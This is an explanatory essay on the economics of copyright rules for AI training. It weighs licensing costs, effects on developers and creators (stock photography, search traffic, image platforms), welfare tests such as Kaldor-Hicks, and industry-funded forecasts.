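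A country can try to stop developers from moving training abroad by applying its rules to imported models. Britain considered requiring every model sold there to have been trained in line with British copyright law, wherever the training took place. Developers might then withhold their models from British users, because licensing training data could cost more than a single mid-sized market brings in. Meta cancelled the release of one of its Llama models in the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation. The EU's later transparency rules for AI have not led developers to withdraw their models, so the outcome depends heavily on what the rule requires. In a trade body's survey, nearly 60 per cent of developers in the EU and UK reported delayed launches, and more than a third had removed or weakened features to comply with regulations, though it is unclear how many of these cases involved copyright.

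This is weak evidence about the United States, where developers train most leading models. Britain's restriction did little harm to British users because developers could train under American law instead. If American courts required licences, the countries that still allowed unlicensed training would be much smaller than the United States, and developers could not quickly move data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars. A strict American rule could therefore slow the development of tools everywhere, including in those countries.

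### Newcomers and established developers

A licence fee is a fixed cost, so it is hardest on companies with few customers. The $488 million bill for books would have been 3 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but it is more than most start-ups ever raise. Large companies also have data that nobody else can buy, because they own social networks or have agreements with them. The UK government reports that content owners with British parent companies made about 14 major deals with AI developers in 2024. All of the buyers were among the same four American companies.

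Opt-outs can protect established developers from newer competitors. Most of the large sites that Fan and colleagues examined began to block AI crawlers only in mid-2023 or later. A company that had already copied them may still have the pages, while a newcomer is blocked. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, has begun to block AI crawlers by default unless the developer pays. Whether the rule favours companies that started early may depend on whether an objection also applies to old copies.

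Developers who publish their methods face a risk that secretive ones avoid. Rights holders forced the removal of copies of the Pile, the public dataset that contained Books3, but they can't demand the removal of a private dataset they don't know about. Li, for example, trained a better version of the medical model on all the articles but kept it private, because it was unclear whether anyone could lawfully release such a model under an open licence. The version that researchers who review medical trials received makes about a quarter more mistakes. The loss is small, but this is one of the few documented cases in which doubts about licences kept a useful tool from the public.

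The burden on newcomers can also be exaggerated. Staff, hardware and energy account for most of the cost of training a leading model, and these costs would keep out most start-ups even if all data were free. Free training in the United States has not produced many small developers. Most new companies adapt an existing model, so a restriction on training from scratch affects them only indirectly. The British proposal to regulate imported models could have hurt them more by removing the models they build on.

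The form of payment also matters, because a company with no revenue would pay nothing if the charge were a percentage of revenue, but the same as everyone else if it were a price per book. Shared collections such as the Common Pile also help small developers more than large ones, because a large company could afford to build its own. Most of the evidence that restrictions favour established companies concerns costs and incentives. No study has compared how many new developers start up under different copyright rules.

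### Delay, higher prices and lower quality

Researchers have measured lower quality more directly than any other effect, and the losses they found are modest. Scores on medical tests fell by one or two percentage points, and the gap was larger where the missing text dealt with subjects that are poorly covered in open sources.

Delay is harder to measure, but a recent experiment suggests that adding data late can make up for much of its earlier absence. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes training models without a particular kind of material and then restoring it. Eleven out of twelve small models trained without documents on astronomy, Chinese or the programming language Rust closed half the gap after training on between 1.9 and 7.5 per cent of the material that a new model needs to reach the same level. In one test of Rust, 18 per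 cent of the attempts by a model that had lacked the material were valid programs when it was restored, against 45 per cent for a normal model. After further training equal to 13 per cent of its training tokens, the figures were 37 and 41 per cent.

The researchers also stopped models with 7 billion parameters from learning to predict the names of capital cities, then restored the names at six different stages. Models that got the names back early did not catch up. Those that got them back late needed only 1 to 22 per cent of the usual number of tokens to catch up, and the later the names returned, the fewer tokens they needed. A model that is already good at language in general picks up a missing subject quickly.

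This experiment weakens the argument that developers can't wait for licences. A company that spends two years negotiating for medical journals can train on everything else in the meantime and add the journals at the end. Its tool would be slightly worse at medicine during those two years. The experiment doesn't resolve the problem of works whose owners never agree to license them, and its models were far smaller than the leading ones.

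Higher prices are likely, but the increase would probably be small for large developers. If licences added a tenth to a company's costs and it passed on the whole increase, a £20 monthly subscription would cost £22, and people who use free versions might notice nothing. The increase also depends on how the developer pays. A royalty on each answer raises the cost of serving every customer, so it tends to raise prices. A single payment before training doesn't change the cost of each answer, so it would affect prices mainly by reducing the number of companies that can afford to compete.

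A long general delay would require more extreme conditions: a United States rule that demanded consent for nearly every page and took effect before any organisation could grant it. Developers could not license most of the web or easily go elsewhere, and the delay would last until Congress, the courts or the owners created a way to pay. A rule that covered only books, news and other works with identifiable sellers would leave developers with most of their present text and a bill that the largest of them could pay.

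## What creators lose, and how much of it is due to training

Generative AI can cost creators money in five ways. A chatbot reproduces a book or article for someone who would otherwise have bought it. A developer trains on a work without paying for a licence. Buyers choose an AI-made picture, song or text over a human-made one. Readers stop visiting a website, or clients stop commissioning work, because software now does the job. And creators who expect such losses may produce less work.

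Unlicensed training isn't equally to blame for all five losses. It is to blame only for losses that would not have happened if the model had been trained solely on licensed works or works that anyone may use. A rule about training can't prevent the others.

### Copies of whole works

Some models can reproduce a book from their weights. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the book, and counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1 per cent. That is a demanding standard, because even a model that gave each correct token a 90 per cent chance would get all 50 right only about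 once in 200 attempts.

Most of the models had memorised little of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. It produced a near-perfect copy of the Harry Potter novel when given only the opening words.

Few readers would get the book this way. Peukert estimates that it takes at least 17 minutes, about $30 and considerable technical skill, while a used copy costs less than $2. Commercial chatbots also have safeguards against long quotations. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ordinary GPT-4o reproduced at most 26 consecutive words from any of 81 books, although much of the books' text remained stored in the model.

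A novel is harder to replace with a chatbot's copy partly because it is long. A poem, a recipe or song lyrics fit into one answer, and asking for them takes no skill, so a copy can more easily replace a purchase or a visit. Even then, a copy doesn't replace a sale if it goes to someone who would never have paid the price. Lutes also describes a harm that requires no copying, in which a chatbot attributes a false story to the New York Times and readers may come to value the newspaper less.

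A model trained on licensed works could still print passages from them, but the owners would have had a chance to set terms, so a licensing rule would deal with most of the loss from copied passages. That loss is probably small for books, and nobody knows how large it is for short works.

### Unpaid licence fees

By September 2025, AI developers had made deals worth at least $300 million with publishers and other content owners, according to Peukert. Most owners had no deal. Judge Chhabria disregarded lost licensing fees because counting them would be circular. Asking what developers would have paid if they had needed permission avoids that problem.

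Developers would not have paid more than a work was worth to the model, which for a single work is close to nothing. Fan and colleagues' small model did no worse without the news publishers' pages, so a developer facing a high price might leave them out. Owners who bargain together could ask for more, because losing all journalism or all recent novels would hurt a model much more than losing one newspaper or one book.

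Creators who bargain one by one may also be paid too little. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that when few firms buy training data, they can hold the price below what would sustain the best work. In the model, the most original creators do worst, because an AI firm prefers data that represent the whole field. The result is theoretical, but the market for training data does have only a few large buyers. Publishers and labels also keep part of any fee, so an author loses less than the developer saves.

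Unlicensed training causes all of this loss, and a rule requiring developers to pay could reverse it. But the fee is a transfer from developers to creators, so it adds to net social benefit only if it leads to new works.

### Competition from AI-made works

Stock photography offers the most detailed evidence on competition. Stock agencies sell ready-made pictures to magazines, bloggers and companies, and give the photographers and illustrators who supply them a share of the revenue. In December 2022, one of the largest agencies began to accept AI-made images if the seller labelled them. For legal reasons, it kept them out of some areas, such as searches involving brand names. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) treats each search keyword as a separate market and compares the markets that admitted AI images with those that didn't, before and after the change. The agency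 fixes its prices, so sellers could not respond by cutting theirs.

A newer summary of the study appears in the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026). The two versions agree about the direction of every change but not about its size:

| Effect of admitting AI images | May 2025 draft | May 2026 summary |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +78% | +136% |
| Active artists | +88% | +47% |
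| Active artists not using AI | −23% | −29% |
| Total sales | +39% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | Fell substantially | −28% |

By the later figures, a market that would have sold 100 images without the change now sells 182, of which 72 are human-made and 110 are AI-made. People who work without AI lost 28 sales, while AI images gained about four times as many. Most of the AI sales therefore didn't replace a human sale. However, buyers on this site pay a monthly subscription, so more downloads may not bring in more money.

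The estimates may overstate the loss. Many artists sell in several markets, and any who shifted work to markets closed to AI would have widened the gap between the two groups without losing income. The estimates may also understate the loss, because image generators in late 2022 were much cruder than today's. Buyers almost certainly treat AI-made and human-made pictures as substitutes. Peukert reports that in real advertising campaigns, about half of AI-made stock photos drew up to 50 per cent more clicks than human-made ones, and the other half drew up to 25 per cent fewer.

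Whether an image generator trained only on licensed pictures would have done the same damage depends on how many pictures its developer could license. One public-domain collection has 12.4 million captioned images, compared with 5 billion in the LAION collection taken from the web. A generator trained on the smaller collection would probably have been a weaker competitor. But the marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied offers almost half a billion images and videos, all from people it has contracts with. An agency of that size could buy or negotiate enough rights to train a generator that competes with its own suppliers. A licensing rule would have delayed image generators, made them more expensive, and earned some photographers money, but it probably wouldn't have kept AI images off the market for long.

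The argument is similar for text. Models trained on open text have matched Meta's older models on some tests, but those tests don't measure whether anyone would buy a model's romance novels. It is therefore hard to judge how much a model with no recent fiction in its training data would harm novelists.

Training matters much more when the product imitates one person, and a rule on training could reduce this kind of competition most. Liu and colleagues cite work by Tuhin Chakrabarty and others in which models trained further on a single author's books wrote high-quality passages in that author's style without copying text from the books. This requires the author's own books, so an author who could refuse permission could prevent it. A general model might still manage a rough pastiche from reviews and quotations. Copyright doesn't protect style, so any claim would have to concern the copying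 done in training.

### Lost visits

Google's AI Overviews are written answers that appear above the ordinary search results and draw on the pages below them. To test how the overviews affect those pages, Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 people in the United States through Prolific, a site where people take part in research for pay. All used Google and Chrome on a desktop computer and agreed to install a browser extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension hid the overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space, while another group saw Google as usual.

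The overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38 per cent. When Google produced an overview, people who saw it clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people for whom the extension hid it. On searches without an overview, the two groups behaved alike. People who saw overviews didn't search more often to make up the difference, and they were no more satisfied with the results. In a later account of the experiment, Agarwal and Sen put the fall at 39.8 per cent and add that the remaining visits were neither longer nor deeper than before. Liu (2026) reports in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* that a second randomised experiment found a similar fall.

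Overviews appeared on 42 per cent of the searches. If those searches would have led to as many clicks as the others had there been no overviews, Google sent websites about 16 per cent fewer ordinary clicks overall. The participants were paid volunteers on desktop computers, and people may behave differently on phones.

Observational evidence points the same way. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that, in a panel of web users, people clicked on a result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with an overview and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. The paper makes no causal claim, and the questions that trigger overviews may need fewer clicks anyway. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey of large publishers by their trade body, Digital Content Next, in which visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025 were a median of 10 per cent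 lower than a year earlier. The publishers had an interest in reporting losses, and the survey can't separate the effect of overviews from other causes.

One early study found no overall harm to news sites. As Peukert describes it, American news traffic held steady relative to the EU after Google introduced overviews in the United States but not yet in the EU. But overviews were rarer then. By one measure, they appeared on 15 per cent of American searches in mid-2025 and 43 per cent a year later. Many readers also go straight to news sites, and the experiment counted only clicks from Google.

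A rule about training would do almost nothing to restore these visits. Google takes the material for an overview from its search index when someone searches, and the model's general skill with language lets it summarise a page it was never trained on. Since 2023, websites have been able to stop Google from training its Gemini models on their content. Liu found that sites that did so still appeared as sources on 40 per cent of the overview pages where they ranked in the top ten, compared with 47 per cent for sites that blocked no AI crawlers.

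Letting sites opt out of the overviews hasn't helped much either. On 31 August 2026, after an order from the British competition authority, Google let every website leave the overviews without losing its place in search. A week later, more than 99.5 per cent of the 14,871 AI-blocking sites that Liu tracked were still appearing as sources, and there was no sign of departures by mid-November. Sites gain little by staying, since Agarwal and Sen found that links inside overviews accounted for only about 8 per cent of clicks. Owners still seem to have good reason to stay, because a site that leaves alone gives its place to a competitor, and the overview remains on the page and keeps absorbing clicks.

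### Lost commissions and unanswered questions

Freelancers have lost work as well. Peukert summarises several studies of freelance websites, which found that demand for translation, writing and graphic design fell after the new AI tools appeared, along with employment and earnings. But on one site, demand for AI-related programming rose by 24 per cent, and jobs building chatbots nearly tripled.

A licensing rule would probably have made little difference to translators, because a developer could train a good translation model on the huge number of documents that governments and international bodies publish in several languages. Routine business writing is also a poor candidate for protection, because the skill it needs doesn't depend on any particular protected work. Graphic designers have a stronger case, for the same reasons as stock photographers, though it is just as uncertain as theirs.

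Activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions without pay, fell markedly after ChatGPT came out, even though no one's licence fee was at stake. Contributors publish under an open licence, so their answers would have been available for training even if developers had been limited to openly licensed works. People asked fewer questions there because a chatbot answered faster. As a result, fewer new answers are available to other programmers and for training later models, but copyright was never the reason people wrote them.

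### A weaker motive to create

Peukert brings together four studies of image platforms, all of which found that people posted less work after AI arrived. The drop was about 20 per cent in the three that give a figure. The studies measured different things, and separating a reaction to training from a reaction to competition requires a closer look at how each one worked.

Sijie Lin, in *Hiding From Generative AI*, studied DeviantArt, a website where artists show their work. On 11 November 2022 the site added an image generator and, by default, made members' artworks available as training data. Digital artists then published 21 per cent fewer works than makers of craft objects, whom a picture generator can't easily replace. The comparison shows that the change discouraged digital artists, but not whether they disliked the training or the competition, because both began on the same day.

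A study of Unsplash, a free photography site, comes closer to separating the effect of training from the effect of competition with image generators. In 2020 the site released 25,000 images for training commercial AI, according to Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*. Peukert and four co-authors compared photographers whose pictures were in the release with those whose pictures weren't. The first group left the site more often and uploaded less, and their new pictures were less novel and varied. Professionals and more successful photographers reacted more strongly than amateurs. After August 2022, when image generators became widely available, the gap in uploads was about 21 per cent. Both groups faced the same generators, so the gap must come from the release, or from what photographers learned about AI by being included in it.

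This is the best evidence that training itself discourages creators, but it doesn't quite support a licensing rule. Photographers on Unsplash already gave their pictures away, so lost income can't fully explain their reaction. Because the site itself released the pictures, a law requiring the developer to get the platform's permission would have changed nothing for the photographers, and only a rule that gave them a say or some payment could have.

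Photographers who leave a website also don't necessarily stop taking photographs. In another of the four studies, posts fell on a platform that introduced generative AI and rose on a competitor that banned it. Some of the apparent fall in supply was therefore people moving elsewhere, but the research on these platforms doesn't show how much. In the fourth study, Goldberg and Lam's estimate of the fall in images made without AI dropped from about 20 per cent in an earlier version to 15 per cent in the 2026 summary.

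The drop can also come from competition alone. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, followed artists on Pixiv, a large site for drawings in the style of Japanese comics, who had not taken up AI as their main tool. After a prominent image generator appeared, illustrators uploaded significantly less. Comic artists changed less, because a comic needs characters who look the same from panel to panel, which generators had difficulty producing. Illustrators' posts lost viewers, and those who drew characters that AI users also favoured, such as Pokémon, cut back most. These illustrators then spread their work over more characters and avoided the tags popular with AI images, which Kim and colleagues describe as a way to hedge risk.

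A model trained only on licensed works would have produced fewer images of Pokémon, since the company that owns the characters could have refused to license them. This might have benefited the Pixiv illustrators, though many of them draw the same characters without a licence.

All these studies concern pictures posted online. Novelists, composers and journalists spend longer on each piece and depend more on publishers' advances and salaries, so a one-fifth drop on an image site is a poor guide to how many books people will write.

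### An illustrator who loses a third of her commissions

Suppose an illustrator used to earn £30,000 a year from commissions and now earns £20,000. The figures in this example are invented, but the causes come from the studies.

| Why the work went | Yearly loss | If developers had trained only on licensed works |
|---|---|---|
| Clients make ordinary pictures with an image generator | £5,000 | Mostly still lost |
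| Clients generate pictures in her own style | £2,000 | Mostly restored |
| Fewer people find her website through search | £1,500 | Still lost |
| Clients have cut their budgets for unrelated reasons | £1,500 | Still lost |

If the licensed generator is as good and as cheap as the present one, she gets back about £2,000 of the £10,000. If it is worse or more expensive, so that a fifth of the clients who make ordinary pictures return to her, she gets back £3,000. She could recover £7,000 only if picture owners refused licences so widely that no useful generator existed. Unlicensed training therefore accounts for 20 to 70 per cent of her loss, depending almost entirely on how good a licensed model would be.

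The rule's effect also depends on whether it covers the software her clients use. A British illustrator may have lost all £10,000 despite her country's strict law, because her clients use models trained abroad.

Her own refusal would help with her style but not with the ordinary pictures, because a generator can learn to draw a cat from millions of other people's drawings. She would recover the £5,000 only if a great many artists refused or the law stopped developers from using all those drawings.

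Licence fees could probably replace only a little of the income that doesn't return. In the middle case, she still loses £4,000 a year from ordinary work. If the training collection included 500 of her pictures, she would need £8 a year for each one to make up the loss. At that rate, licensing a collection of 5 billion images would cost £40 billion a year.

The illustrator can't identify these causes from her accounts, and clients who stop calling seldom explain why. Surveys that ask creators how much AI has cost them are therefore weak evidence about causes. People who have lost work are also more likely to respond. The surveys can still show which occupations are in trouble if the organisers choose respondents at random instead of inviting a trade body's members to reply.

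### Who gains, and how the losses are spread

Some creators earn more because of AI. In an experiment that Peukert cites, people doing professional writing tasks finished about 40 per cent faster with AI, and the quality of their work rose by nearly 20 per cent. Lutes gives the example of a singer who can't afford a songwriter but can now make a record with AI-written material. No songwriter loses a commission in that case, but one does when a singer who could afford a songwriter uses AI instead.

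The number of active artists on the stock-image marketplace rose by 47 per cent in the later estimate, while nearly three in ten of those who worked without AI left. The newcomers are mostly not the people who left, so the rise does not help photographers who have given up. Average quality rose by 10 per cent overall and by 2 per cent among images made without AI, which suggests that the weaker human sellers left. Those who stayed moved towards specialised subjects, whereas AI images clustered around similar content, which may limit their value to buyers.

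Losses on the marketplace also varied by subject. Goldberg and Lam found the largest growth in sales and the heaviest displacement in small, specialised markets, where production shifted almost completely to AI. Photographers who take pictures of people lost less, possibly because of a rule unrelated to training. The law requires a signed release from anyone whose likeness appears in a commercial image, which may be harder to arrange for a computer-generated face.

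Labels may also help, though they didn't stop buyers here from choosing AI images. *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* (Makridis, 2026) argues that if audiences value human-made work, reliable proof of who made it becomes economically important. Such proof would help most for painters, novelists and musicians whose audiences care about the person behind the work, and least for people who sell pictures of office furniture.

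Creative work as a whole may become less varied even while individuals do well. Studies that Peukert cites found that when artists used AI, their most novel works became more novel but their average work became less so. Payment may also go to those who already have the most. Agarwal and Sen expect that large publishers will be able to negotiate licences with Google but small ones won't, which would leave the small ones with fewer visits and no fee.

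## How gains and losses are compared

Nearly every copyright rule for AI would help some people and hurt others. Someone who knew all the effects of a rule would still need a test for deciding whether the gains justify the losses. Several tests exist, and they can give opposite results on the same facts.

### Four tests for a change in the law

The strictest test is the Pareto test, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, which a change passes if somebody gains and nobody loses. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a looser one. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead, whether or not they pay anything. Comparing rules by net social benefit amounts to applying this test. Some people accept it only if the winners do pay the losers. Others give more weight to a pound gained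 or lost by a poorer person, because an extra pound matters more to someone who has little.

Suppose a country requires AI developers to buy licences for training, and the developers pay 10,000 authors £20 million a year, an average of £2,000 each. The government proposes to let developers train without paying. The developers' shareholders would gain £24 million a year, because the developers would save the fees and £4 million in negotiating costs. Users would gain £16 million from better and cheaper tools. Authors would lose the £20 million. A few of them would give up writing, and readers would lose £8 million worth of enjoyment from the books those authors would have written.

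To set the weights, suppose that the typical author earns £15,000 a year, the typical user or reader £30,000 and the typical shareholder £60,000, and that a pound counts for half as much to someone with twice the income. If a user's pound counts as one, an author's counts as two and a shareholder's as a half. In the last column of the table, the government also makes developers pay authors £20 million for new books, through an agency that costs the developers £3 million a year to run.

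| Yearly gain or loss | Free training | Free training, with weights | Free training plus payment, no weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' shareholders | +£24m | +£12m | +£1m |
| Users | +£16m | +£16m | +£16m |
| Authors | −£20m | −£40m | £0 |
| Readers | −£8m | −£8m | £0 |
| Total | +£12m | −£20m | +£17m |

Training without payment passes the Kaldor-Hicks test because the winners gain £40 million and the losers lose £28 million. It fails the Pareto test, and it also fails the test that requires compensation, because nobody pays the losers. Weighting gains and losses in favour of poorer people makes it fail as well.

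With the payment, the change passes every test if each author gets back what they lost. In practice, an agency would probably pay by formula. An author who used to negotiate £50,000 and now gets £2,000 would be worse off, so the change would still fail a strict Pareto test. The payment also has to be for new books. If the agency paid authors for old books whether or not they wrote again, the readers' loss would remain and the total would fall from £17 million to £9 million.

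The weighted result depends on who owns the copyrights. If publishers kept three-quarters of the fees, and their shareholders were as rich as the developers', free training would produce a weighted gain of £2.5 million instead of a weighted loss of £20 million.

Supporters of the Kaldor-Hicks test argue that because a government makes thousands of decisions, people who lose from one will gain from others. This argument fails if the same people keep losing. A freelance illustrator may lose from a rule on AI training, then from a rule on AI-made images, and gain little from either.

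### Payments and real losses

A payment from a developer to an author is a transfer, so the £20 million in fees in the example cancels out. The £12 million total is £16 million in benefits to users plus £4 million saved on negotiation, minus £8 million for the missing books. The total would be the same if the fees were ten times larger, as long as nobody behaved differently because of them.

A fee affects the total when it changes behaviour. If an author stops writing because the fee has gone, readers lose a book and nobody gains it. If a developer raises its price to cover the fee and a student stops using the chatbot, this is a deadweight loss. Lawyers' time also counts as a loss, because they could have spent it on something else.

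Whether a payment cancels out also depends on whose gains count. The UK government treats licence fees between British firms as a transfer, but treats fees that British creators lose to foreign developers as value leaving the country. If all the shareholders in the example lived abroad, free training would cost Britain £12 million a year, although the world would gain £12 million. Britain and the United States could therefore apply the same test correctly and choose opposite rules.

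### What AI is worth to its users

The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson wrote in the Wall Street Journal that Americans got about $97 billion in consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024, while OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned roughly $7 billion in US revenue. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quotes the passage in *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

Most people pay nothing for chatbots, so prices show little about what the tools are worth to them. The economists instead used online choice experiments. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, describe the method:

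1. They asked each respondent one question: would you give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a certain sum?
2. They picked the sum at random, from $1 to $500 in the latest version.
3. They worked out what share of people refused each sum. Together these shares form a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value per user.
4. They multiplied that average by the number of users and by twelve months.

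Collis put the value of AI to its users in 2024 at about $97 billion, by multiplying 82.3 million users by $98 a month for twelve months. About 44 per cent of users would give up AI for a month for $1, while 12 per cent would not do so for $400.

The estimate has since nearly doubled. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put it at $116 billion a year in July 2025 and $172 billion in March 2026, when the average value per user was $124.50 a month. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives $183 billion for July 2026. The increase after March came from new users, while the average value per user fell slightly.

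The average is far above what a typical user would accept. In March 2026 half of users would have given up AI for about $11 a month. If everyone valued it at that amount, the total would be $16 billion instead of $172 billion. About 12 per cent of respondents refused even $500. The researchers counted them at $500 each, which contributes about $60 of the $124.50 average. Nearly half the total therefore comes from about an eighth of users, and a limit above $500 would have made it larger. The question was also hypothetical, and people may choose differently when real money is at stake.

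Because people already have the tools, the researchers asked how much they would accept to give them up, not how much they would pay to keep them. The amount people would accept is usually larger. This difference matters for authors too. Suppose training on an author's books is worth £1,000 to a developer. The author would want £5,000 to allow it but could afford only £200 to prevent it. Where the law requires permission, removing that requirement costs the author £5,000 and is worth £1,000 to the developer, so the change fails the Kaldor-Hicks test. Where training is free, requiring permission is worth £200 to the author and costs the developer £1,000, so that change also fails. In this case, the test would therefore leave the country with whichever rule it already has.

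Users got $97 billion in value from generative AI in 2024, far more than the $7 billion its sellers took in, but this comparison doesn't show what a copyright rule would do. The $7 billion is revenue, so sellers' costs must be subtracted to find their gain, and neither figure includes creators' losses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their work is not a full welfare analysis.

More importantly, the survey question was about losing every AI tool, and no serious proposal would have that effect. A licensing rule might make the tools somewhat worse or more expensive. A 2 per cent fall in their value would lose American users about $3.7 billion a year, and a 10 per cent fall about $18 billion. Nobody has measured how much less people would value a slightly weaker chatbot. The survey does suggest that one good chatbot can largely replace another, because people who used several tools didn't value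 AI significantly more than people who used one. A rule that drove one model off the market might therefore do users little harm, while a rule that weakened all of them would do more.

The economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025) notes that $97 billion is close to the $119 billion that the American film and sound recording industry added to GDP in 2024, but warns that the two figures measure different things. GDP measures production, so the $119 billion leaves out the surplus viewers get from the many films they value at more than the ticket price.

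### Totals for whole industries

British politicians and campaigners often compare AI's expected contribution to the economy with that of the creative industries. The UK government's impact assessment puts AI's contribution at £55–140 billion, based on an estimate by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It puts the creative industries' contribution at £146 billion, nearly 6 per cent of the economy. Both figures are gross value added, which is the value of what firms produce minus what they buy from other firms.

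The first figure is a highly uncertain estimate of what AI use across the whole economy might add in 2030. The second is everything the creative industries produced in 2024. It includes £62 billion from software and computer services, and therefore much of the AI industry. Without them, the figure is about £84 billion. Copyright also matters outside the creative industries. Creative PEC (2026), a British research centre on these industries, cites an estimate of £156.8 billion for a different group, firms that rely on copyright more than average.

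A rule on AI training would change at most part of AI's contribution to the economy and part of creative output. If a new exception raised AI's contribution in 2030 by 1 per cent and cut creative output outside software by 1 per cent, the gain would be £0.55–1.4 billion and the loss about £0.84 billion, so the country could be better or worse off overall. Nobody knows either percentage, and one could easily be ten times the other. The government put no money value on any of its options.

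Growth rates alone don't show whether a copyright rule does more good than harm. Output in the creative industries grew by 60 per cent between 2010 and 2024, compared with 24 per cent for the whole economy, while copyright law stayed much the same. The government expects the AI industry to contribute £20–90 billion in 2030, a range it gets by assuming that the industry's 2024 contribution of £12 billion will grow by between 10 and 40 per cent a year. That figure could count for or against a copyright rule only if someone showed how the rule changes the growth rate.

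### Forecasts and who paid for them

Several consultants and academics have tried to estimate the part that depends on copyright. For Britain, the consultancy Public First forecast the effect on GDP, and Europe Economics (2025), in *Estimating the impact on investment of a commercial TDM exception*, forecast the effect on investment. TDM stands for text and data mining. The consultants Thelle, Tranholm-Mikkelsen and Andersen (2026), in *The TDM equation*, and the economist Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, made forecasts for the EU. Technology companies or their trade body, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), paid for all four.

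| Forecast | Who paid | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Microsoft | In 2035 AI adds £290bn to UK GDP if developers need licences for everything, against £510bn under a free exception |
| Europe Economics | CCIA | UK investment is $1.4–2.7bn lower in 2025 without a commercial exception |
| Thelle and colleagues | CCIA Europe and Google | Restricting mining puts €600bn a year at risk in the EU |
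| Biga | Meta | By 2035 EU GDP is €942bn higher with an opt-out than with opt-in, and another €258bn higher under a free exception |

Thelle and colleagues reach €600 billion by adding four losses. The largest, €275 billion, comes from weaker AI, and the main evidence for it is an experiment with a small version of the Swiss model Apertus. Its developers fine-tuned one copy on a full set of examples and another on the same set without those whose licences restrict reuse. The copy trained without them scored 0.25 on a test of knowledge and step-by-step reasoning, compared with 0.51 for the other, but did almost as well on simpler tasks. The restriction applied only to fine-tuning, as it did for Li's medical model, which lost only 1.2 percentage points, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of losing books and web pages from initial training. A large company could also pay people to write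 the missing examples.

Another €175 billion comes from assuming that restrictions would delay AI adoption by a year. Thelle and colleagues support this assumption with a survey in which 53 per cent of EU firms cited unclear legal consequences as a reason for not using AI, but those consequences could involve much besides copyright. The other €150 billion comes from lost research and AI production.

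Thelle and colleagues also start from a high figure, assuming that widespread use of AI would raise EU GDP by 8 per cent over ten years, or about 0.8 per cent a year. They estimate that AI would partly replace growth from older technologies, leaving a net gain of about 0.35 per cent a year. On that basis, the €450 billion they attribute to delay and weaker AI would shrink to about €200 billion. CCIA's press release, *Rewriting EU AI and Copyright Rules Puts €600 Billion at Risk* (2026), called the study independent and didn't mention who had paid for it.

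The two EU forecasts also differ on the current law. Thelle and colleagues think the EU's exception, which lets owners opt out, already allows AI to reach its full potential, while Biga estimates the cost of the opt-out at €258 billion. Biga acknowledges that every rule divides gains and losses between AI companies and rights holders, and that no rule gives both sides the most they could have.

Europe Economics relied partly on a poll of 500 people who develop, invest in or otherwise work with AI in Britain. The respondents estimated how much British AI work would continue without a copyright exception. Most of them would benefit from an exception, so their answers have the same weakness as surveys that ask authors how much AI has cost them. Investment also isn't a benefit in itself.

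Three British publishing bodies, including the News Media Association, paid the consultancy Oliver & Ohlbaum to review the two British forecasts and a third by the Centre for British Progress, a think tank. According to the News Media Association's *Big Tech 'Fantasy Economics' Fails To Demonstrate Weakening UK Copyright Law* (2026), the consultants found that none of the three had estimated the effect on the creative industries or shown that copyright held AI back more than energy, skills or computing power did. They also objected that all three ignored the growing market for licences. The consultants had a paying client too, but readers can check for themselves whether the forecasts estimated the effect on the creative industries.

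CCIA replied the same day, in *Oliver & Ohlbaum's attack on UK AI sector research* (2026), that each study measured one effect and that the government should combine the studies with other evidence in a full assessment. That is a fair defence, but it means their results should not be quoted as the net cost of a copyright rule. Less than three months later, CCIA said in a press release that restricting mining "could cost the EU economy up to €600 billion annually".

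CCIA also argued that a British exception wouldn't hurt the licensing market, because developers can already train on the same data in other countries. If so, an exception would do British creators little harm, but it would also bring little benefit to British users, who can use the models trained abroad. That makes Public First's £220 billion gap between the strictest and the freest rule hard to believe, unless Britain also kept out foreign models or restricted how chatbots look things up.

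University of Cambridge researchers concluded that there was no proof that copyright reform would boost investment, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Government's proposed 'opt-out' model for training AI* (2025). But this lack of proof is not evidence that reform would have no effect, and comparisons between countries show more AI activity where copyright exceptions are broader.

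### Losses that money measures badly

Income figures show no loss when an illustrator loses her commissions and takes an office job at the same pay. But if she would have accepted £4,000 a year less to keep drawing, she is £4,000 a year worse off. Economists could ask illustrators about this as they asked chatbot users. Some illustrators would refuse any sum, so the result would again depend on the limit the researchers set.

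Status is harder to count because it partly depends on how people compare with one another. If AI helps a newcomer overtake an established painter, the newcomer gains much of the status the painter loses. If people stop admiring drawing skill altogether, everyone who spent years learning to draw loses status and nobody gains any.

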